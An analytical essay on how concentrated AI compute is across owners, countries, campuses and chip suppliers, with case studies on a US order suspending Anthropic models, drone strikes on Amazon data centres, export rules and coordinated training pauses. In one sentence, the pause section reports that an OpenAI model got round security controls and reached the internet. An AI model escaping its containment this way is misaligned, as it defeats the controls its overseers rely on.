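A joint table shows how two layers overlap. Suppose five companies hold 28, 20, 20, 18 and 14% of all compute, and five countries host the same percentages. The table shows one possible arrangement. Each cell gives the share of all compute that the company in that row holds in the country in that column.

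| Company | Country V | Country W | Country X | Country Y | Country Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 28% |
| B | 7% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| C | 7% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 20% |
| D | 6% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 2% | 18% |
| E | 5% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Total | 28% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 100% |

The Nakamoto coefficient for a single layer depends only on that layer's totals, so it is 3 for companies and 3 for countries however those totals are split across the table's 25 cells.

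Entropy can measure how closely the layers are linked. Applying the entropy formula to the 25 cells gives the joint entropy, H(company, country). Subtracting the entropy of the companies leaves the conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the country of a randomly chosen chip remains once someone knows its owner:

$$H(\text{country} \mid \text{company}) = H(\text{company}, \text{country}) - H(\text{company})$$

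Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the owner reduces the uncertainty about the country:

$$I = H(\text{country}) - H(\text{country} \mid \text{company})$$

In this table, each layer has an entropy of 2.29 bits and the joint entropy is 4.52 bits. The conditional entropy is therefore 2.23 bits and the mutual information is 0.06 bits, so knowing a chip's owner barely helps predict where it is. If each company kept all its chips in a different country, the conditional entropy would be zero and the mutual information would be 2.29 bits.

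Real layers of AI compute are strongly correlated. Eight campuses held a majority of the compute in Epoch AI's sample in June 2026. A new calculation from Epoch's estimates gives an entropy of 2.92 bits for the division of their compute among campuses and 2.52 bits for the division among owners. Each campus has one owner in the data, so the mutual information between campus and owner is also 2.52 bits. Knowing the owner leaves only 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the campus, all of it from Microsoft and SpaceX, which have two campuses each. All eight campuses are in the United States, so the country adds no information.

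Each site normally has one owner and one location, and each company has one home country, so separate coefficients for facilities, owners and countries can partly count the same fact several times. For example, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the compute, which makes both the provider layer and the nationality layer look concentrated.

Ownership and location are less closely correlated, because American cloud companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's ownership estimates don't yet include where each company's chips are. A full joint table for AI compute would need the owner and location of the same chips on the same date.

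### Coalitions of companies and countries

A joint table makes it possible to count groups that mix kinds of holder, such as one company and one government. A cross-layer coalition holds a chip if it includes either the chip's owner or the country where the chip is. For a set S of companies with shares $a_i$ and a set T of countries with shares $b_j$, the coalition's share is:

$$\text{share}(S,T) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{j \in T} b_j - \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in T} w_{ij}$$

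Here $w_{ij}$ is the share in the cell for company i and country j. Subtracting these shares avoids counting the same chips twice. The cross-layer coefficient is the size of the smallest coalition whose share exceeds the threshold.

This number can never be higher than the lowest single-layer coefficient, because the permitted coalitions include those made up only of companies or only of countries. Allowing mixed coalitions can only add ways of reaching a majority. If three companies have a majority, for example, the smallest cross-layer coalition has at most three members.

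In the five-company example, the largest company and the largest country have 28% each and overlap in 3% of all compute. Together they hold 28 + 28 − 3 = 53%, so the coefficient falls from 3 to 2. The next table compares this arrangement with two others that have the same company and country totals.

| Arrangement | Overlap of the two largest | Their combined share | Cross-layer coefficient | Mutual information |
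|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company in its own country | 28% | 28% | 3 | 2.29 bits |
| Independent layers | 7.8% | 48.2% | 3 | 0 bits |
| The table above | 3% | 53% | 2 | 0.06 bits |

In the independent case, every company spreads its chips over the countries in proportion to their size, so the overlap is 28% of 28%, or about 8%. The coefficient falls to 2 only if the overlap is below 6%, so the largest company must keep an unusually small share of its chips in the largest country. Mutual information is a poor guide to this because it averages over the whole table, while the coalition's share depends only on the cell for the largest company in the largest country. An analyst who saw 0.06 bits might wrongly treat the layers as independent.

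Often only the totals are available, but they still limit the answer. Two holders with 28% each can have a combined share of 28% to 56%, depending on the overlap. The lower limit for the coefficient is the number of shares it takes to exceed the threshold, starting with the largest from either layer and assuming no overlap. Here the first two add up to 56%, so the coefficient must be 2 or 3.

When one layer fits entirely inside another, combining members of both in a coalition can't lower the coefficient. Suppose a coalition includes a campus that belongs wholly to Google. Replacing the campus with Google adds no members and can't reduce the coalition's share, so the smallest coalition never needs a campus. In the June sample, the cross-layer coefficient for campuses and owners is therefore 3, the same as for owners alone. The minimum rule is correct for nested layers but can overstate the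 coefficient when layers cut across each other.

Sorting holders by size may not reveal the smallest coalition, because the largest holders' shares can overlap. *Parameterized algorithms for Partial vertex covers in bipartite graphs* (2019) proves that a version of the general search problem is hard, so a quick method that works for every large table is unlikely. Tables for AI compute are small enough to check by brute force. Ten companies and 20 countries form only 4,525 groups of up to three members.

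For AI compute at a threshold of half, the cross-layer coefficient is 1, because the United States alone has a majority. Mixed coalitions start to matter at higher thresholds. In Xie and colleagues' projections for 2030, the United States has 73% of AI-oriented capacity, and exceeding 80% takes three countries. The United States and Google would together exceed 80% if Google's compute outside the country were a little over 7% of the world total. If Google keeps its 25% share of the world total, that would be about 29% of its own stock. This calculation combines a projection in gigawatts with an older estimate in H100-equivalents, so it only illustrates why the missing figure, the share of Google's compute outside the United States, matters.

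Whether these coalitions have any power depends on their aim. The definition fits a threat to withhold compute, since either the owner or the host state can shut a data centre down, but keeping it running requires both. In the five-company table, a coalition needs seven members to include both the owner and the host state for a majority of the compute, compared with six if each company stays in its own country. In this example, overlap makes a shutdown harder to organise but makes it easier to keep a majority running.

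Blockchain operators have run into a similar problem. A participant in *Decentralization* (2025), a survey of people who run blockchain nodes, gave an example of "decentralization theatre" in which a network has a high Nakamoto coefficient but 70% of its voting power runs on one hosting provider. The voters are separate on paper, but the hosting provider alone could stop most of the voting power. Ovezik and colleagues account for such links by treating geography as a dimension that applies to every other layer, from hardware to governance.

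### The variance of lost compute

Overlap affects who can act on the same chips, while the other kind of correlation affects how much compute the world could lose at once. A short derivation shows how this second kind weakens the protection of having many holders.

Suppose each holder fails with probability p during some period. Let $X_i$ be 1 if holder i fails and 0 otherwise. The lost share of compute is:

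$$L = \sum_i s_i X_i$$

The expected loss is p, however the compute is divided. The variance, which measures how far the loss tends to be from its average, depends on both the division and the correlation. Each $X_i$ has a variance of p(1 − p). If every pair of holders has a correlation of r, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always fail together, each pair has a covariance of rp(1 − p). Adding up the terms gives:

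$$\text{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\left[\sum_i s_i^2 + r\sum_{i \ne j} s_i s_j\right]$$

The first sum is the HHI on its scale from 0 to 1. All the products of shares together add up to 1, so the second sum is 1 − HHI, and the variance becomes:

$$\text{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\left[HHI + r(1 - HHI)\right]$$

The part in square brackets acts as an HHI adjusted for correlation, and its reciprocal is an effective number of independent holders. Five equal holders have an HHI of 0.2. With r = 0.5, the adjusted value is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the effective number falls from 5 to about 1.7. If each holder has a 1% chance of failing, the expected loss stays at 1% of compute, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 7.7 percentage points.

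The table shows the effective number for several values of r. The rows for chip owners and campuses use the HHIs calculated earlier from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Holders | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal holders | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Chip owners, December 2025 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 39 tracked campuses, June 2026 | 21.7 | 18.0 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
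| 1,000 equal holders | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With a correlation of r, the effective number of holders can't exceed 1/r, however many there are. If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand equal holders are worth about two independent ones, which is little more than five equal holders are worth. At that correlation, adding campuses would reduce the variance very little, but giving them separate power or software could reduce it a lot. With a correlation of 0.01, the number of holders still matters a great deal.

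A single value of r is crude, because two campuses with the same owner or on the same grid are more likely to fail together than two distant strangers. Each pair can have its own correlation $r_{ij}$, with $r_{ii}$ equal to 1:

$$\text{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\sum_i \sum_j s_i s_j r_{ij}$$

If campuses on the same grid always fail together and different grids fail independently, the double sum equals the HHI for grids. Choosing a larger unit therefore means assuming perfect correlation within it. The two meanings of correlation are also related, because holders that overlap in another layer often share a cause of failure.

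### Models from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have dealt with the same problem for decades and call it common-cause failure. A nuclear plant may have several backup pumps, but they are of little use if one mistake disables them all.

The simplest treatment is the beta-factor model, in which a component fails either by itself or together with the whole group (PTC, *Common Cause Failure Models*, a help page for reliability software). Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from the shared cause. When failures are rare, β is almost the same as the correlation r, because two given components fail together with probability of about βp and the variance of each is about p.

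Correlation makes large losses much more likely. If five equal holders each have a 1% chance of failing in a year, and they fail independently, the chance of losing a majority (three or more) is about 1 in 100,000. If half of each holder's failures come from a cause shared by all five, that chance rises to about 1 in 200, around 500 times as high, even though each holder's own chance of failing is still 1%.

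The risk of losing a majority depends on what causes the correlation, even when r and the variance are the same. Suppose each of the five holders still has a 1% chance of failing and r is about 0.25. If the correlation comes from one cause that hits all five, the chance of losing at least three is about 1 in 400. If it comes from ten separate causes that each hit one pair, the chance is about 1 in 3,600, because two of those causes have to strike in the same year.

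The alpha-factor model can tell these cases apart because it records how many components fail in each event. If $n_k$ is the number of events in which exactly k of the m components failed, then:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

If one cause could disable all five holders, about 94% of events would disable a single holder and 6% would disable all of them. If there were only the paired causes, every event would disable two holders.

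The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses alpha factors in its risk models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that calculates them separately for different kinds of cause. For one type of pump failure in groups of two, both pumps were disabled in 1.07% of all failure events, but in 3.47% of those with environmental causes, such as fire or extreme temperature, and 1.94% of those caused by human error. A single value of r would hide such differences in AI compute too, because a flood and a bad software update spread in different ways.

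### Why r is hard to estimate

Joint failures are rare, so there is little data for estimating how likely they are. Ma and colleagues report that the American nuclear industry's database has 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020. Events in which the whole group failed fell from 25 to 2. They warn that the parameters will become harder and harder to estimate.

AI compute has no comparable record, and even a long quiet period would be little help. If a shared cause strikes once in 200 years, as in the example, there is a 95% chance that it won't strike in a given decade. Independent holders would almost certainly also go a decade without losing a majority, so observers could hardly tell the two cases apart. The stock of AI compute can also triple in a year, so ten years of data would mostly cover chips, sites and software that no longer matter.

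Borrowing a correlation value from another industry is also risky. The nuclear database covers failures within one reactor unit, and Ma and colleagues report concern that applying its parameters across several units would overstate the risk, because equipment in different units is probably less closely linked. Applying a correlation measured within one campus to campuses a thousand kilometres apart could also overstate the risk.

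Nuclear analysts can model a shared cause explicitly when they know what it is, and Ma and colleagues recommend this over a general parameter for digital control systems that affect several components. An analyst of AI compute can likewise calculate what would happen if a particular supplier failed, and use r only for causes that nobody has identified.

### Nvidia and TSMC

If chip designers were a fourth layer, that layer's Nakamoto coefficient would be 1, because Nvidia's chips provide over 66% of AI compute in Epoch AI's estimates. Some owners depend on Nvidia less than others. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of it from its own TPUs, while most of the compute at the other four large American companies came from Nvidia.

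If a fault disabled every Nvidia chip, at most about 6.8 million of the 20 million H100e would be left, and Google's TPUs would make up about 59% of them. The coefficient for owners would fall from 3 to 1. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range for the TPUs, 3.1 million H100e, Google would have just over half of what remained if the other surviving chips were unchanged. The ordinary provider coefficient doesn't reflect this, because it treats an H100e from Nvidia and one from Google as interchangeable.

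A fault that affected every Nvidia chip would be an extreme case, since the company has sold several generations with different designs and a hardware flaw might affect only one. But the Blackwell generation alone made up about half of the world's peak capacity by mid-2026. Governments that want their own compute often share this exposure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, found that Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the national infrastructure projects it tracks.

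More chip designers would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but most designers use the same manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which all rely on TSMC to make and package their advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's market share will probably shrink as its largest customers design their own chips, and that TSMC makes those too. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, but its products were only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

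The dependence may be narrowing to one production process. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, new chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to TSMC's N3 process in 2026. A defect in that process could affect all four designers at once. The factories TSMC is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany would help if a disaster struck Taiwan, but might not help if the process were at fault.

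Chips already installed would keep running if TSMC stopped production. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. If TSMC could no longer make dies but could still package existing ones, shipments might continue for about 16 weeks. If packaging stopped as well, shipments would end after about 8 weeks.

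Suppose the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise have tripled over the year, as it did in 2025. After a year without new dies, the stock would have grown by a factor of only 1.4, and owners would have 47% of the compute they expected. If packaging also stopped at the start of the year, they would have 39%. These figures assume steady growth and no stockpiles of dies or finished chips.

Such a loss might barely change the Nakamoto coefficient. If every owner's growth stopped in the same way, the world would have less than half the expected compute, but the owners' shares would stay the same. The coefficient would still be 3, and the HHI wouldn't change either. In reality, Chinese companies' share would probably rise because Huawei could keep producing.

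### Shared software

Otherwise unrelated holders may depend on the same software. Programs for Nvidia chips mostly rely on the company's CUDA software, and a provider may run the same management system at all its sites. A bad update could stop campuses on different grids and in different countries. Epoch AI's estimates divide compute by chip and owner but not by software, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of compute a fault in a given program could disable.

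The damage also depends on whether holders can manage without the software. Brown gave Ethereum's block-assembling firms a lower weight for this reason. A cloud company has some protection if it can quickly restore an earlier version or updates one site at a time. Two companies with identical software can therefore have very different correlations if they install updates differently.

### Links that shares leave out

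The TSMC example supports a broader objection to the Nakamoto coefficient, the Gini coefficient and entropy, which record what each participant holds but not whom it depends on. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) argues that these measures "see attributes more readily than relations", and regards those dependencies as the essence of decentralisation.

Their main example is federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model on data that stays with its owners. Each computer sends updates to a central server, which combines them. If 100 computers each do 1% of the work, the Nakamoto coefficient is 51, but training stops if the server fails. The server might do so little computing that a list of shares would leave it out.

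Their alternative represents a system as a graph, with participants as points and connections as lines. An analyst also has to name an "anchor", such as ownership or authority. When the anchor is ownership, for instance, Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses are two places but a single centre. Two further measures show how much the system depends on individual points and connections.

The objection holds for measures that use one list of shares, but Szeląg and colleagues overstate it when they write that the Nakamoto coefficient derives control from node counts alone, since the coefficient takes account of how much each holder has. A joint table also captures some relations, such as which company's chips are in which country, but it becomes unwieldy for long chains of dependence. For example, a developer may rent from a specialist cloud company that leases a building from someone else and buys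 power from a local utility. Adding each link to the table multiplies the number of cells, while a graph needs only a few more lines.

Companies keep many of their contracts private, so a graph may omit connections and make two holders look independent when they share a supplier. A graph that records only whether a connection exists also treats a supplier of 1% of a company's compute like a supplier of half. Szeląg and colleagues' framework evaluates a system at one moment, so an analyst needs a new graph after each new rental agreement. The result still depends on which anchor the analyst chooses.

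Figures for each company's share of compute are most useful when combined with a graph of who rents from whom. CoreWeave had about 4% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it looks minor in a list of owners. A graph would link it to Microsoft and OpenAI, its two largest customers in early 2026. Weighting those links by the amount of compute each customer rents would show how much compute each could lose if CoreWeave failed.

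## Which layer says most about which risk

Governments can take compute away from its users by giving orders to companies, companies by cutting off customers, and attackers by damaging buildings. A layer is informative about one of these risks if someone tracking it could see how exposed they are and whether their exposure is growing.

### Four tests for a layer

The most basic test of a layer is whether it matches the unit that the threat acts on. A fire damages a facility, so a breakdown by provider is little help in judging fire risk.

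The measure also has to vary enough to show change. The coefficient for countries would stay at 1 even if the American share of capacity fell from two thirds to 51%. A coefficient that stays at 1 can describe a grave exposure but not the trend, which the American share itself would show.

The coefficient for tracked campuses also has a data quality problem, because it can rise when Epoch AI adds entries to its directory, even if no compute moves.

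Finally, it matters how quickly users can move to other holders. Suppose a user gets a fraction d of its compute from one holder, the interruption lasts T days, and the user needs m days to find a full replacement. The loss, in days' worth of the user's normal compute, is:

$$\text{loss} = d \times \min(T, m)$$

When a provider shuts down for 60 days, a developer that gets half its compute there loses 30 days' worth of its total compute if it finds no replacement. If it replaces the lost compute in 10 days, it loses five days' worth.

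The time a customer needs to find replacement compute depends partly on how many others are looking for it. If a holder with a share s of all compute disappears, the remaining holders can take on all its work only if they have spare capacity equal to at least s/(1 − s) of what they already use. That fraction is 33% for Google and about 4% for the largest campus. One customer leaving Google might find room elsewhere in a week, but if all of Google's customers left together, they might need months.

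### Orders from a government

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone.

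The government was worried about a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was narrow and didn't justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The company complied anyway. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 19 days. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

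The order took away models, not chips, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Still, it shows that for this kind of threat, the jurisdiction layer is more useful when it sorts compute by company nationality than by territory. The government acted through an American company, so customers lost Fable 5 wherever the data centre that served them was. A list by territory would have made a customer served from a European data centre look safe. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

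The coefficient by nationality varies little, though. It was 1 both before the order and after Anthropic restored access. A European government would learn more from the share of its country's AI services that depend on American companies, which could fall as alternatives appear.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 depends instead on the customer's home country. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting compute in third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*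 (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. That is about half a per cent of the 145,000 needed for a training run like Grok 4's.

If a Malaysian company rents several thousand H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, the chips count as Malaysian by both territory and the owner's nationality, but the American rule applies because the customer is Chinese. Identifying this exposure in advance would require a list of users by the location of their parent company's headquarters. Epoch AI's user estimates cover only five American developers, so the amount of compute exposed is unknown. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

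The rule may also change the shares it depends on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exemption for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. This could give American companies a larger share of the compute in those countries.

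The legal basis for the US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips is less certain than its reach. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its export regulations didn't cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access.

### Is territory the basis of state power?

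Lehdonvirta and colleagues call territorial jurisdiction the most enforceable kind and the one that every state has, however small. They suggest that a country with suitable chips could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training begins. In their 2023 census of six cloud companies, 17 countries hosted chips suited to training. Another 13 had only an older chip that was more useful for running finished models. The six companies had no AI chips in the rest of the world.

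The argument assumes that a developer needs the compute in that country. Experts interviewed for the same study said that developers could usually send training work to American data centres without much loss of performance. A small country that insisted on audits might therefore lose the business. It would have more influence over services that must run close to their users, such as voice assistants, and over work with data that can't legally leave the country.

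Richardson and colleagues add that a state with a legal claim to a data centre may not control it, because control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. This also weakens claims based on nationality, since the United States might have to negotiate with a host country before it could use an American operator there. But in June 2026 the United States didn't need a host country's help, because Anthropic could turn off the models itself. Territory is the better guide to inspections, building permits and electricity, while nationality is more useful for orders that a head office can carry out.

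### When a company withdraws a service

Anthropic's American customers lost a supplier in the June shutdown. The order didn't forbid them to use Fable 5, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6, wasn't an easy replacement because the company had limited it to vetted partners at the government's request. Older models were still available.

Buying Fable 5 through several cloud companies did not protect customers when the model became unavailable, because they still had only one supplier of the model. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that it returned first on Anthropic's own platforms, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. A list of chip owners would have made a customer using all three clouds look well protected, but its risk depended on how much of its work relied on one developer.

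For a developer that rents its chips, concentration is best measured by who owns them, because the owner can withdraw them. Two Amazon sites supplied roughly half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If Amazon had withdrawn both and Anthropic had gone 19 days without a replacement, Anthropic would have lost the equivalent of 8 to 11 days of its normal compute.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI restricted its models entirely by choice, so these cases are weak evidence about what companies would do on their own. A dispute in which a chip owner cuts off a tenant would be a better test, but the contracts are mostly private. There is also little public information about how long a developer would need to switch providers, which depends on spare capacity and on how much software it would have to rewrite for different chips.

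The provider layer matters most if the main danger is the power of the companies that sell AI, as the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders believe. This assumes that companies decide how to use their position. They do decide what to charge and whom to accept as customers, but in June a government order forced Anthropic to give up a flagship product. Where a government can give such orders, a list of companies leaves out the party that makes the decision.

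*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, an online forum post, raises another objection. It separates developing AI from providing AI services and from controlling what the systems do. A few companies could develop all the best models while millions of users decide what to do with them. Amazon, for example, has the final say over its servers but lets customers run what they like because it needs their money. A commenter replied that whoever has the hardware and software can cut everyone else off. The June shutdown supports the commenter, at least about access, because users had a great deal of control over Fable 5 until Anthropic turned it off.

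### Losing a site

In March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates has three availability zones, which are separate data centres meant to back each other up. Two were badly impaired. The third kept working, but some of its services depended on the other two, according to an Amazon statement in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

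TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that many customers' backup plans relied on several zones in one region. Using several zones protects against a fire or a local power cut, but a war can damage all of them. The damage interrupted banking, payments and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery. Three weeks later, Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain and said Amazon was helping customers move their work to other regions. It is unclear how much AI compute went offline. The 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no cloud region in either country with any of the five Nvidia chips they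 looked for, though that may have changed by 2026.

The facility layer fits this threat only if it groups sites that one event could affect. The provider layer would not have shown the danger, since a customer could have become much safer by moving from the Emirates to an Amazon region in Europe without changing providers. A worldwide list of campuses isn't much better. On Epoch AI's central estimates, even the three largest campuses had only about 9% of the world's AI compute in late 2026, so losing any three looks manageable globally, but it would not have been manageable for a bank that ran everything in the affected region.

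Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), treat data centres as possible targets in a rivalry between states. They expect a state that fears a rival's lead in AI to threaten to disable the rival's most advanced projects, and they think this could deter both from racing ahead. The strikes in the Gulf show that data centres can become targets in a war, but they are much weaker evidence for this theory of deterrence, because the known damage was to ordinary cloud services, not a frontier project.

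The theory also assumes that a project depends on a few sites and that rivals know which ones. A developer could keep copies of a model elsewhere, so losing a site might delay the project without ending it. The relevant measure for this threat is each site's share of the project's compute, not its share of the world's. Developers have good reason to keep secret how they divide a project's compute among sites.

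### Agreeing to slow down

Frontier developers could coordinate to make AI safer or to protect themselves from competition. In either case, the compute holders that matter are the companies that train the models, whether or not they own the chips.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to acting on this.

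The companies then slowed down separately. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that Anthropic won't use a new frontier model to improve later models' capabilities for 14 days after training it. The delay may not leave chips idle, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects and can use the same chips to serve customers.

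An effective pause in training has to include nearly every developer that could continue alone, so the number of such developers is a better measure here than the majority coefficient. At the end of 2025, there were at least five, not counting Chinese developers. The majority coefficient was 2, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had a majority of the compute that the five largest American developers used. That figure is misleading because if only those two had stopped training, the other three would still have had about 2.8 million H100e, or 19 times what a run like Grok 4's needs.

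Having only a few developers also makes an agreement to pause legally risky. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that US antitrust law normally weighs the benefits and harms of an agreement between competitors, but courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A company that pauses on its own takes little legal risk because there is no agreement, while a formal pact would be highly risky. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, would be easier to defend.

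The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. He describes the option of limiting the compute a company may use to make models more capable, but prefers to ban the training and release of models above a certain capability unless they have suitable safeguards.

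### Why few holders can be useful

A low coefficient means that a few decisions can affect most of the compute. That is worrying if those decisions cut off people's access, but helpful if they implement a safety rule. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good point for regulating AI partly because its supply chain is concentrated and it is easy to detect and measure.

Compliance with a halt on training is easier to check when there are few developers. If each of n developers has to check all the others, they need n(n − 1) checks. That is 20 for five developers but 11,990 for 110, the largest number that could have matched Grok 4's training run at the end of 2025. A shared auditor would need only one check per developer, but finding and inspecting 110 developers would still be much harder than finding and inspecting five.

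*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers do part of this work, much as banks check customers for money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They already have billing data and basic information about how their machines run. From these they could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used, without reading its code. Checking what data went into the model would require much more access. Only customers with very large workloads would face these checks.

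The proposal works best when the provider and the developer are different companies. But Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, whose parent companies own large stocks of chips, together had about 52% of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. Heim and colleagues anticipate this problem and say the rules should also cover a company's internal use. The company would then be reporting on itself, so a regulator would need an independent way to check its reports.

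Supervising only Google, Microsoft and Amazon would also leave the 45% of AI compute owned by others unsupervised. Supervising the seven largest owners would still leave out 4.3 million H100e, enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs of Grok 4's size if the remaining owners could pool them. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, so the scheme depends on many governments adopting it.

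Concentration may also help the companies that regulators are supposed to control. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, according to UA.News, that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public. Oversight is easier when few organisations hold the compute, but someone must also be able to overrule the overseer. Sastry and colleagues count the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute. They recommend exempting small users from controls, reviewing the controls regularly and attaching legal safeguards to them.

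The table matches each threat with the layer and measure that suit it best. It lists government orders and export rules separately because they act on different units.

| Threat | Best layer | Suitable measure | Main data gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government order to a company | Jurisdiction, by company nationality | Share of a country's AI services or compute that depends on companies from one foreign state | Many data centres abroad have no identified operator |
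| Export rule on rented compute | Jurisdiction, by the customer's headquarters | H100e that companies from each country rent abroad | Rental contracts are private |
| Company refusing or losing service | Provider: chip owner for developers, model developer for other customers | Largest supplier's share of a user's supply, and the time needed to replace it | Contract terms and switching times |
| Physical loss of a site | Facility, with sites grouped by region | Share of a user's compute that one event could disable | Epoch AI's directory covers about 46% of the world's AI compute, and users seldom disclose where their work runs |
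| Coordinated control of frontier development | Provider, by user | Number of developers that could do a frontier training run alone | Chinese developers' compute, and how much each developer can spare for one run |
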